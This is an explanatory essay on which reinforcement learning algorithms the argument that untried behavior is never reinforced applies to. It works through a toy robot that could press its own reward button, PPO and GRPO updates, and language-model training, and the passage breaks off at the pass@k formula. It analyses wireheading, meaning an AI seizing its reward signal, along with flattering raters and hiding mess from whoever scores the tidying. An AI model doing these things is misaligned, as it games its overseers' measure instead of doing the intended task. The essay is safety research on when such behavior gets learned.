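# Which reinforcement learning algorithms the sampled-behavior argument applies to

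## The argument that untried behavior is not reinforced

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. In each situation, the system takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that it collects more reward in future. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go and chess, teach simulated robots to walk, and turn raw language models into assistants that follow instructions.

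The reward is a proxy for what the designers want, and a capable system might find ways to get the reward without doing the intended task. In the extreme case, it seizes control of the reward itself, for instance by taking over the device that issues it. Writers on AI safety call this wireheading. One reply is that reinforcement learning strengthens only what a system has actually done, so a strategy the system never tries is never strengthened, however much reward it would have brought. This is the sampled-behavior argument. Whether it holds depends on the learning algorithm, because algorithms differ in whether they strengthen only behavior the system has tried.

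### A robot with a reward button

A hypothetical robot in an untidy room can tidy up, idle, or walk to a desk where someone has left the button that issues its reward. At the desk, it can go back or press the button.

| Situation | Action | Reward | What follows | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | Tidy | 1 | Episode ends | 0.7 |
| Room | Idle | 0 | Episode ends | 0.2 |
| Room | Walk to the desk | 0 | Robot is at the desk | 0.1 |
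| Desk | Go back | 0 | Episode ends | 0.99999 |
| Desk | Press the button | 10 | Episode ends | 0.00001 |

The robot has been to the desk during training but has never pressed. Pressing is therefore an untried action, meaning one that does not appear in the data collected so far from the real environment.

The probabilities in the last column make up the robot's policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. In practice the policy is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from the start to an ending, and its trajectory is the sequence of situations, actions and rewards along the way, such as "walk to the desk, go back, collect nothing."

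Reward is what an action brings at once, while value also counts what comes later. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, defines the Q-value of an action as the total reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot's episodes are so short that $\gamma$ can be 1. The value of a situation is the average of its Q-values, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each action.

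Pressing the button has a Q-value of 10, but the robot presses it on only one desk visit in 100,000. Under the robot's current behavior, being at the desk or walking there is therefore worth 0.0001 on average, far less than tidying, which is worth 1. If the robot always pressed the button on arrival, the walk would be worth 10. Both values for the walk are correct, and it matters a lot which one an algorithm tries to estimate.

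That is roughly the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. An on-policy method learns about the policy that collected the data, so its estimate for the walk should end up near 0.0001. An off-policy method can learn about a different policy, including the best possible one, from data collected by another source, such as human demonstrations. Murphy lists REINFORCE, an early and simple method, and PPO, a later refinement of it, as on-policy methods that learn a policy directly. Q-learning is off-policy and learns Q-values, and the system then picks the action with the highest Q-value.

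Reinforcement learning methods also differ in whether they learn a model of their surroundings. A model-free method adjusts the policy or the value estimates directly from experience. A model-based method first learns to predict what follows from an action and what reward it brings, then uses those predictions to choose actions, either by computing a policy from them or by looking ahead before each move. The advantage of a model is that a system that can practice on its own predictions needs fewer trials in the real world.

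Finally, developers make systems explore, because a system that always takes the action that looks best so far may never find a better one. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with probability ε. Suppose ε is 0.1, and tidying and going back still rank highest. Random choices would then take the robot to the desk in one episode out of 30 and make it press on one visit in 20. It would press about once every 600 episodes, compared with about once in a million episodes under the policy in the table.

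### The premises

Written out, the sampled-behavior argument has three premises.

1. An update strengthens only actions that the system has taken.
2. The system does not carry out the extreme strategy early in training.
3. Nothing else raises the strategy's probability.

These premises imply that the system does not learn the extreme strategy. The reasoning is valid, so any dispute has to be about the premises.

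The argument's main source is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, describes reward as a signal that reshapes the trained system, whereas people commonly think of it as the system's goal. The signal makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. For example, a robot that earns reward for putting trash in a can gets better at noticing trash, picking it up and dropping it in, without needing to think about reward.

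In the original essay, Turner claimed that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this claim as not true in general and instead emphasized the reinforcement of actions in situations. The premise about updates is also stated here in terms of actions in situations.

The most compact statement of the argument came later, in a footnote to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024). Turner explained that in PPO's update equations, the reward works roughly like a learning rate for each pair of situation and action in the data. A pair that led to a good result gets a large update, while a pair that is absent from the data has no update for the reward to scale. Turner concedes in another footnote that the quantity in the equations is strictly the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that situation.

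The premise about early training seems to hold for the robot under its present policy. In 10,000 episodes it would visit the desk about 1,000 times, with about a 1 percent chance of pressing the button even once. With ε-greedy exploration, the premise fails within roughly the first thousand episodes. Long strategies are much harder to find by chance. If seizing the reward took ten steps in a row, each with a one-in-twenty chance, random draws would complete the sequence about once in ten trillion attempts. The premise is therefore more believable for the elaborate schemes that people fear most than for pressing a button within reach.

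Turner grants that if the system presses the button early on, while exploring, it becomes more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button away from the system until it can model how pressing would change it. He expects a system that understands this to leave the button alone, because pressing would train it away from what it already cares about. The premise that the system doesn't try the behavior is therefore partly something developers have to make true.

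This argument is separate from the essay's main claim, which concerns what the trained system aims at. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, and he denies that reinforcement learning generally produces such systems. His denial does not follow from the fact that untried actions are not reinforced, as an example in the essay shows. If you eat pizza because you expect it to be rewarding, the reward strengthens that way of deciding, and you become a little more of a reward-seeker without having tried anything unusual. A robot could in principle change in the same way by tidying for the sake of the points, without ever touching the button.

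### The algorithm that never has to try

Turner's essay also contains the clearest counterexample to a general version of the argument. Value iteration is a classical method that keeps a table with one value for every situation and repeatedly applies the rule

$$V(s)\leftarrow \max_a\left[\,r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the situation that action $a$ leads to. Each pass over the table carries value one step back from where the reward is, an operation that specialists call a backup. Turner imagines a drug that would be extremely rewarding but is on the other side of the world. After enough backups its high value arrives at your present location, and the policy that the method computes sends you across the world to take cocaine.

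The calculation for the robot's room takes two passes, with all values starting at 0. In the first pass, the desk's value becomes 10, the reward for the better of its two actions. The room's value becomes 1, the reward for tidying, because the desk's value was still 0 when the pass began. In the second pass, walking to the desk gives no immediate reward but leads to the desk's value of 10, which is more than the 1 for tidying, so the room's value becomes 10. The resulting policy is to walk to the desk and press the button. The robot has never pressed the button, and the calculation doesn't require it to have moved at all.

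Theorems guarantee that procedures like this one reach the best policy, under certain conditions. Turner replies that these conditions do not hold in the real world. He argues that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so a sensible system won't explore that way and won't explore wireheading either. He concludes that the theorems don't apply "even in spirit".

The argument that untried behavior is not reinforced applies well to algorithms that learn by trying actions. Q-learning, for example, is guaranteed to find the best policy only if every action in every situation keeps receiving updates. The argument applies poorly to value iteration, which computes a policy from a complete and correct description of the environment, including its rewards. Nobody has such a description in practice, but a system can partly overcome this by learning a decent one from experience,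 without ever trying the behavior in question. Even without its guarantee, Q-learning may still find the best policy. A learner that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions may also come to favor some untried actions, though it may be wrong about them.

On September 18, 2023, Turner added a note to the top of the essay restricting it to "the model-free policy gradient setting", with PPO and REINFORCE as examples. A policy gradient method uses the collected trajectories to estimate which direction of change in the policy network's weights would raise expected reward, then changes the weights in that direction. The original text defined its scope more loosely. Turner wrote there that the choice of algorithm might matter. He had started from model-free methods, had looked at a few model-based ones, and thought the key lessons would carry over. He also allowed that some algorithm might train systems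 to pursue reward.

The restriction affects how much reassurance the argument can offer. Turner's 2024 memo attacks a passage in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which says that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal and so tends toward wireheading. Turner calls this nonsense and answers that in the most useful modern methods, reward controls the strength of parameter updates. After rejecting this and several other arguments for catastrophe, he says he is more optimistic, though he says he is not arguing that alignment is easy. But Bostrom's book describes reinforcement learning as the gradual construction of an evaluation function, which assigns values to situations or to actions in situations. That description fits Q-learning and programs that learn to evaluate board positions but fits REINFORCE badly,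 so to some extent Bostrom and Turner are right about different algorithms.

### Two exceptions

The clearest statements of the argument came from readers of the essay. One commenter, Wei Dai, had sketched how a reward-seeker could emerge in a system that receives its reward as one of its inputs. If the system is curious, it will notice the number and may eventually ask itself whether trying to increase it would be a good idea. If it answers "bad", the training process might detect that a slightly modified system that answered "good" would collect more reward, and change the system in that direction.

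Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had helped shape the essay, replied in the comments that the algorithm is not that clever. If the system never explores answering "good", he wrote, "there's no gradient in that direction". The gradient is the list of changes that an update makes to the network's weights, and a policy gradient method computes it from what happened during training. Pope added that one could design a training process with the foresight described in Dai's story, but policy gradient methods don't have it.

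Matthew "Vaniver" Gray objected that if a single number inside the network sets how hard the policy tries for reward, the gradient will surely push that number up. Oliver Sourbut then stated the claim more precisely. He said the gradient would push toward the more rewarding answer if training could explore without limit what would have happened otherwise, but real training never can. So in policy gradient estimation from samples, without lookahead, "an action which has never been tried can not be reinforced", unless function approximation carries over to it what the network has learned about other actions. Sourbut also doubted that such simple methods would be the first to reach human-level AI, and pointed to DeepMind's game-playing programs, which do look ahead.

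The statement includes two exceptions. The more obvious one is lookahead. If the robot can predict that pressing brings 10, it can compare pressing with going back before it has done either.

Function approximation means using one set of network weights for all situations and actions. Training the robot to press a doorbell in another room changes those weights, which may well make it more likely to press the button on the desk. This could not happen with a table that has a separate entry for every situation and action. Modern systems use networks because a table would be too large and because their designers want learning to spread from one case to others. The exception is therefore always present in these systems, but how far the learning spreads, and in which direction, varies.

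Gray's objection is best understood as another case of this. He accepted that the algorithm cannot reinforce an action in the environment that the system has never tried, but he argued that rewarding tidying might strengthen a general setting, "try harder for reward", which would then affect what the system does at the desk. Turner answered that this assumes the network already has such a setting. He doubted that a freshly initialized network does, and he expected simpler habits to earn the reward first and leave little for the gradient to improve. Both points are reasonable for a network that starts from random weights, but they are weaker for a language model trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, as Turner acknowledged in 2025.

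Another exchange under the essay concerns how much the argument would establish even if all its premises were true. Steve Byrnes defended the importance of incomplete exploration. A learner that explored everything would eventually drop an anvil on its own head, so real learners must leave some things untried. Paul Christiano replied that this would steer a system toward the task and away from reward only if doing the task and getting reward never diverged in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave a more ordinary example. A system that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like. It can discover this without unusual exploration, because slightly flattering answers appear in the samples all the time and the updates strengthen them. So even if the sampled-behavior argument holds for an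 untried action like pressing the button on the desk, it doesn't rule out a robot learning to push the mess under the bed, where whoever scores the tidying won't look.

### What to ask of an algorithm

Knowing where an algorithm's candidate behaviors come from helps determine whether the argument applies to it. In REINFORCE, the candidates are the actions the system took. Value iteration considers every action in the table, whether or not the system has tried it. Other algorithms get their candidates from a search or from imagined trajectories.

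An action's score may be the reward that followed it or an estimate from a learned network. The network will output an estimate for pressing the button whether or not anyone has ever pressed it. That estimate could be far too high or far too low, and no observed reward for pressing corrects it until the robot presses the button.

The remaining question is whether behavior is selected only in training or also at run time. A policy network that acts on its probabilities alone will press the button with roughly the probability that training gave that action. A system that searches ahead before each move can choose to press it at run time, even if no update ever made pressing more likely.

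## Policy gradients that credit only the actions taken

Nobody can check every possible trajectory, so a policy gradient method uses the trajectories the system produced to calculate how to change the network's weights. This calculation leaves out any behavior the system didn't try.

### From every trajectory to the sampled ones

Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under the current policy, and $R(\tau)$ for its total reward. Expected reward is then

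$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The sum includes every possible trajectory, even the one in which the robot walks to the desk and presses the button. A change in the weights alters only the probabilities, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Computing it in this form would take a complete list of trajectories and their rewards. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the standard way around this. The gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, which means that $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$. Substituting this into the sum gives

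$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

The result is an average over trajectories that the policy itself produces, and sampling is enough to estimate an average.

The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms for the starting situation, for each action the policy chose and for each response of the environment. Only the policy's terms depend on the weights, so the rest disappear, and the method works without any knowledge of how the environment behaves. With $N$ sampled trajectories, the estimate is

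$$\nabla J(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(\tau_i)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Score-function policy gradients raise or lower the log-probability of each action taken, in proportion to how well things went afterwards. Their name comes from the statistical term for the gradient of a log-probability, the score function.

The sampled-behavior argument depends on the last step, which replaces an expectation over all trajectories, weighted by their probability, with an average over $N$ runs. A trajectory that does not occur in those runs adds nothing to the average, however large its reward would have been.

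REINFORCE, the simplest method in the family, changes the weights by $\alpha(r-b)e$. Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ the reward, $b$ a number called the baseline, and $e$ the score of the action taken. In practice, $r$ counts only the rewards that came after the action, since an action can't affect what happened before it. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and so their gradients add up to zero:

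$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

A good baseline is the value of the situation, because subtracting it from the return gives an estimate of the advantage. The robot's room has a value of 0.7, so tidying has an advantage of 0.3, while idling and walking to the desk and back each have an advantage of −0.7. An action that earned no reward therefore becomes less likely, even though no one set a penalty for it.

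Stanford's 2026 lecture slides *Policy Gradients* illustrate this with a simulated humanoid rewarded for moving forward. Across one batch of trajectories, it falls backwards, falls forwards, stands still, takes a small step before falling backwards, and takes a large step backwards followed by small steps forwards. The update encourages it to fall forwards. Walking would earn far more reward, but the update can't encourage it because no trajectory in the batch includes any walking.

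### What PPO and GRPO change

REINFORCE has to discard its data after each update, because the average is valid only for the policy that produced the samples. PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, reuses each batch for several updates. Lambert gives one to four as common practice. To correct for the change in policy along the way, PPO weights each sampled action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one,

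$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

and maximizes the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

where $A_t$ is the estimated advantage and the clip function keeps the ratio within $\varepsilon$ of 1. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the one in ε-greedy exploration.) If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, an action with a positive advantage gains probability until it is 20 percent above its old level. Its gradient is then zero unless a later step brings it back down. An action with a negative advantage stops in the same way at 20 percent below. Clipping doesn't apply when an update has moved an action the wrong way, so the next update can still correct it.

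Every term in this objective contains an action from the batch. The ratio can change how much a sampled action counts, but it can't add a term for an action that wasn't sampled. According to the Stanford slides, the policy that collected the data must give some probability to whatever is likely under the new one. A softmax policy, the usual kind, always meets this condition in theory because none of its probabilities is exactly zero, but a finite batch can still miss a rare action.

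Clipping slows the learning of rare actions that do turn up. If a batch contains a press of the button, PPO can raise the probability of a press at the desk only from 0.00001 to about 0.000012 before the gradient stops, provided that no single step overshoots the limit. Lambert describes the same problem in language models, which produce text in small units called tokens. A token that leaves the clipping range gets no gradient, which can keep a model from learning a key reasoning step it rarely takes.

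PPO usually also trains a critic, a network that estimates values, and uses its estimates as the baseline. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, does without one. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose that eight copies of the robot start in the room, and seven tidy while one walks to the desk and presses the button. The average reward is 2.125. The press gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each tidying robot gets about −0.4, so a single press is enough to turn the update against the intended task. Because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, it would still be about 2.6 if the button gave a reward of ten million instead of ten. Some developers leave out the division, as in the Dr. GRPO variant, and the advantage then grows with the button's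 reward.

If all eight robots tidy, every reward equals the average, so there is nothing to learn from the group and no term appears for the button. GRPO often also includes a penalty for drifting from a frozen earlier copy of the model. This penalty can raise the probability of an action that nobody sampled by pulling it back toward its earlier level, regardless of the reward that action would get.

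Several other methods credit only what they sample. In rejection sampling, developers generate many answers, keep the best-scoring ones and train the model to imitate them. Expert iteration repeats this cycle with the improved model. Evolution strategies add random noise to the weights, run each altered network, and shift the weights toward the alterations that scored well. An altered network may press a button that the original would almost never press, but the reward counts only if it presses the button during a run.

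### The exact gradient and its estimate

A policy network gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{z(s,a')}}$$

To keep generalization out of the picture for now, assume that the robot has a separate logit for every situation and action. The exact gradient then has a simple form, which Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use as their starting point. For episodes as short as the robot's, it is

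$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z(s,a)}=d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

where $d(s)$ is the average number of visits to the situation per episode. The push on an action's logit is therefore its probability times its advantage, scaled by how often the choice comes up.

| Action | Visits per episode | Probability | Advantage | Exact push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
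| Idle | 1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.14 |
| Walk to the desk | 1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.07 |
| Go back | 0.1 | 0.99999 | −0.0001 | −0.00001 |
| Press the button | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.00001 |

The exact gradient's push on pressing, the untried action, is positive, but it is 21,000 times weaker than the push on tidying.

A sampled estimate is correct on average, but nearly every batch gives the wrong value. Only about 1 percent of batches of 10,000 episodes contain a press. In the other 99 percent, pressing gets essentially no push. In a batch with one press, the push is about 0.001, a hundred times the exact value.

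This helps settle part of the dispute between Wei Dai and Quintin Pope over whether there is a gradient toward an answer the system never explores. The exact gradient has a small component in that direction, but the estimate that developers compute almost never does. Pressing is outside the robot's effective support, the set of behaviors likely enough to occur at least once in as many samples as training can feasibly draw.

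### After the first press

Suppose the robot does press once, and it updates after every episode with a learning rate of 0.1. The update raises the logit for pressing by about 1 and lowers the logit for going back by about 1. The probability of pressing at the desk rises about sevenfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 13,500. The walk to the desk also gets credit, because the reward came after it, and its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Together, these changes raise the chance of a press in the next episode from one in a million to about one in 45,000.

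That is a large jump, but it isn't yet enough for training to favor walking to the desk. With the room probabilities in the table, walking there has a positive advantage only if the robot presses on at least one visit in 13. Reaching that rate would take about five sampled presses at this learning rate. Until then, nearly every trip to the desk ends without reward, and the update pushes the robot back toward tidying. If the update averaged over a batch of 10,000 episodes, a single press would shift the logits by only one ten-thousandth as much.

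Training also reduces the number of chances to press. Walking has a negative advantage, so on average each update makes it rarer. At a learning rate of 0.1 per episode, the robot makes about 20 desk visits in 10,000 episodes, compared with 1,000 if its policy stayed fixed. The chance of at least one press falls from 1 percent to about 0.02 percent. So for this robot, the sampled-behavior argument is stronger than the raw probabilities imply, as long as the designers add nothing to keep it exploring.

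### How long a rare best action takes

With enough training, the agent might eventually find the button anyway. Mei and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient converges to the best policy when it uses exact gradients and a separate logit for each action, provided that training has some probability of starting in every situation. The proof did not establish how fast the policy converges.

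Mei and colleagues then derived one. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in expected reward after $t$ updates is at most

$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any time during training. If training starts with all $K$ actions equally likely, the bound becomes $5K^2/t$. Starting from a probability of 0.00001, as with the button, the bound is uninformative for the first ten billion updates.

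The bound is loose for a choice as simple as the one at the desk. With the rewards rescaled to 1 for pressing and 0 for going back, and the theorem's step size of 0.4, pressing becomes the more likely action after about 125,000 exact updates, all made at the desk.

The full problem is much worse, because the robot stops walking to the desk long before pressing becomes likely. According to the equations for the robot, the number of updates needed with the exact gradient has more than 6,000 digits. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this case, since the robot always starts in the room. For behavior that is both rare and some steps away, even knowing the gradient exactly would make little practical difference.

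A decent alternative can be enough to greatly delay learning the best action. Mei and colleagues compared two starting policies for a choice among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Both gave the worst action a probability of 0.94. When the best action started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy came close to optimal in about 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000. Each action's update scales with its probability, so in the slower run the second-best action's probability grew first and drew probability away from the best action.

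*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of delay can be arbitrarily long when one possible output earns the highest reward, one earns a mediocre reward, and the rest earn less than the initial average. If the best output starts out rare enough compared with the mediocre one, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre output and stays near it for that long. Here, tidying corresponds to the mediocre output and pressing to the best.

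Developers usually consider getting stuck like this a fault. Shang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could result in a model that met only the easier one. Rewarding only full success could teach it to meet both. A safety argument that relies on a system getting stuck therefore depends on a fault that developers are working to fix.

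Shang and colleagues also proved that if two reward functions differ only on outputs that are improbable at the start of training, training on either one gives nearly the same policy, even with exact gradients. The outputs must be less probable than a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time, so the theorem is more informative about short training runs than long ones.

Designers can also change the objective so that rare actions keep some probability. They often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. Mei and colleagues showed that with such a bonus and exact gradients, the policy approaches its target exponentially fast, although that target is a compromise between reward and randomness. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes another approach, a penalty that grows as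 any action's probability nears zero. Both methods raise the probability of pressing the button, along with every other rare action, even if the robot has never pressed it, so they violate the premise that nothing else raises the strategy's probability.

### How updates move the actions not taken

Even without an exploration bonus, a sampled update changes more than the action it credits. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if one action gains, others have to lose. When the robot takes an action with advantage $A$, the logit of each action $k$ in that situation changes by

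$$\Delta z_k=\eta A\,(\mathbf{1}[k\text{ was taken}]-\pi_k)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. The table shows what happens when the robot idles, and what happens when it tidies.

| Action | Probability now | After idling: logit | After idling: log-probability | After tidying: logit | After tidying: log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
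| Tidy | 0.7 | +0.49η | +0.25η | +0.09η | +0.04η |
| Idle | 0.2 | −0.56η | −0.80η | −0.06η | −0.11η |
| Walk to the desk | 0.1 | +0.07η | −0.17η | −0.03η | −0.08η |

Idling has an advantage of −0.7, so when the robot idles, the update lowers the logit of idling and raises the logits of the other two actions. Walking to the desk still becomes less likely, because the logit of tidying rises seven times as much as that of walking, and the probability of tidying increases by more than the probability of idling falls. Walking also becomes less likely when the robot tidies.

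The effect reverses if the punished action is dominant. Suppose the designers change the rewards so that tidying has an advantage of −0.7. When the robot tidies, the update raises the log-probability of walking by 0.18η. It also raises the log-probability of an action that the robot has never taken in the room, and whose probability is close to zero, by about 0.11η. So the premise that an update strengthens only actions the system has taken is false if read literally, even when each action has a separate logit.

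A weaker version of the premise is true. An untried action's gain in probability doesn't depend on the reward it would earn, so a harmless untried action and a catastrophic one gain the same amount if they were equally likely before. But a system that keeps getting punished for its usual behavior becomes more likely to try something new, and once it does, the reward for the new action affects what it learns.

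Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) showed how much language models can learn this way in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They split the training signal for math problems in two, training some models only on their correct answers, with a reward of 1, and others only on their wrong answers, with a reward of −1. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, and each generated eight answers to each of 7,500 training problems.

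Training that only penalized wrong answers worked about as well as standard methods. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 94.0 percent on the MATH test set with one attempt per problem, compared with 93.9 percent after GRPO and 94.5 percent for the original model with its reasoning mode on. Training that only rewarded correct answers did not improve Qwen3-4B. It did improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the first attempt, but with more than eight attempts per problem, that model solved fewer problems than before training.

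Zhu and colleagues explain these results with a token-level version of the logit rule. Their objective uses probabilities where REINFORCE uses log-probabilities, which changes the size of each logit update but not its direction. Rewarding a sampled token lowers the logits of all the others, including those that would have led to another correct solution. Punishing a wrong token raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. The model improves because the tokens to which it already gave high probability were often right. They conclude that the method refines existing knowledge and does not introduce entirely new behaviors.

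Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, emphasize the downside of the same rule. Each time training rewards one valid solution, the logits of valid alternatives fall. Punishing errors doesn't bring those alternatives back, because most of the resulting increase goes to tokens that are already dominant. Once an alternative is so rare that a batch is unlikely to contain it, no sample can restore it. They describe this loss as irreversible and call the result an absorbing state.

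That goes further than their proof, which shows only that a rare token's logit barely moves when training punishes another token. The rare token's probability can still rise if the punished token was the dominant one, as with the robot's untried action. The loss may well be permanent in practice, though the mathematics doesn't require it.

The remedy, anchored policy optimization, is itself an exception to the sampled-behavior argument. When the model makes an error, the update lowers the probability of the wrong token and raises the probability of other tokens that were likely under the original model, usually its top eight. It therefore strengthens tokens that were not sampled at that point. On five math benchmarks, it raised the average first-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 50.7 percent, versus 48.7 percent with GRPO. Because it restores only tokens that were already likely under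 the original model, it would do little for a one-in-100,000 strategy when the vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens.

### Rewarding a disposition instead of an action

So far every action has had its own logit, but in a real network, actions share weights. Matthew Gray objected in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target* that the gradient would raise a shared weight that sets how hard the policy tries for reward.

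The arithmetic supports him if the network has the structure he describes. Suppose the robot's network already contains a correct prediction of each action's immediate reward, including 10 for pressing the button. The network multiplies this prediction by a single weight $w$, initially zero, and adds the result to the action's logit. For each action the robot takes, the gradient for $w$ is the action's advantage times the difference between its predicted reward and the average prediction under the policy.

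When the robot tidies, the push is $0.3\times(1-0.7)=0.09$. When it idles or walks to the desk, the push is $-0.7\times(0-0.7)=0.49$. Every action in the room therefore raises $w$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ reaches 1.15 after about 80 episodes, even if the robot hasn't pressed the button in any of them. At that value, the robot presses the button on half of its visits to the desk.

Shang and colleagues give a general formula for this kind of spillover. In their model, each output has a list of features, and outputs with similar features share weights. An output's logit changes with its own probability and advantage, and also with those of every other output, in proportion to how much their features overlap. If a rare output's features don't overlap with any others, its logit changes only slightly. In the robot's case, tidying and pressing share the feature "predicted reward," and pressing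 has ten times as much of it.

Turner had doubted that such a setting would exist, and had also replied that simpler habits would use up the available gradient. His example was a system that already grabs and licks any lollipop it sees. It gets the reward without thinking about reward, so a reward-seeking motive would add little.

Whether that is enough depends on which forms first, the tidying habit or the connection to $w$. If the robot's separate logits learn alongside $w$, they slow its growth but don't stop it, and the robot takes just under 200 episodes instead of 80 before it presses on half of all desk visits. If the robot already tidies 99.9 percent of the time before the connection to $w$ forms, there is almost no gradient left for $w$, as Turner predicted. The average push on $w$ from the room is then about 0.001 per episode, compared with 0.21 in the original case.

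Gray accepted this as a real reason, but a much more contingent one than the claim that no gradient exists. He expected that someone could design a training schedule that encourages a general drive for reward, and that someone would try. Turner's essay itself mentions that with a broad enough mix of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task might strengthen reward-related thinking, while each specialized habit would be strengthened only by its own task. Turner also told Gray that if such a motive were present, he would expect it to grow into a substantial influence, though he was very uncertain.

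Gray considered one more defense of Pope's position, that trying harder for reward may itself be an internal action, which the system would have to take before training could reinforce it. He found this strained, since a system would probably get hooked the first time it considered the idea. Another respondent agreed but added that the idea might be hard to discover, and that training would strengthen it only if it produced better actions than the rest of the network.

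The sampled-behavior argument works better for some systems than for others. A language model that reasons in writing samples its thoughts one token at a time, so a thought it never writes gets no direct credit. But a weight like $w$ isn't sampled, and it receives a gradient whenever it could have affected the action taken, even while it is still zero.

Gray's objection therefore holds only conditionally. Rewarding ordinary tidying can make the robot more likely to press the button for the first time if tidying and pressing depend on the same internal setting and the network already predicts that pressing brings reward. Since the robot has never pressed this button, that prediction would have to come from elsewhere, such as text about reward buttons or experience with similar buttons in other rooms.

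## How far policy-gradient training takes language models beyond what they already do

The sampled-behavior argument should apply most clearly to language models trained with policy gradients on answers that a program can check. The model writes an answer, the program marks it right or wrong, and the update credits only what the model wrote. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and use it mainly for mathematics and code. Since 2025 they have disagreed about whether it teaches a model anything it could not already do. The dispute concerns mathematical ability rather than seizing a reward button, but it has produced the best evidence so far on how much sampling limits what training can find.

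### Which algorithms train today's models

The training of open models is much better documented publicly than that of the leading models. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it to train R1, a reasoning model whose weights and training method it published in 2025. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, call GRPO the dominant recipe for this kind of training. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) write in *MInTRL* that most published methods learn from the current policy's own samples.

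OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they use reinforcement learning, but they generally do not publish the update rule behind their current models, the number of samples, or how much a critic, a teacher model or a search contributes. It is reasonable to guess that much of this training uses policy gradients, but anyone who applies the sampled-behavior argument to these companies' models is relying on that guess.

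### Counting successes in many attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts. In 256 attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If training then raises its success rate to 90 percent, the usual single-attempt test shows a large improvement, even though the model could already produce the solution.

Researchers separate the two cases with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

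$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

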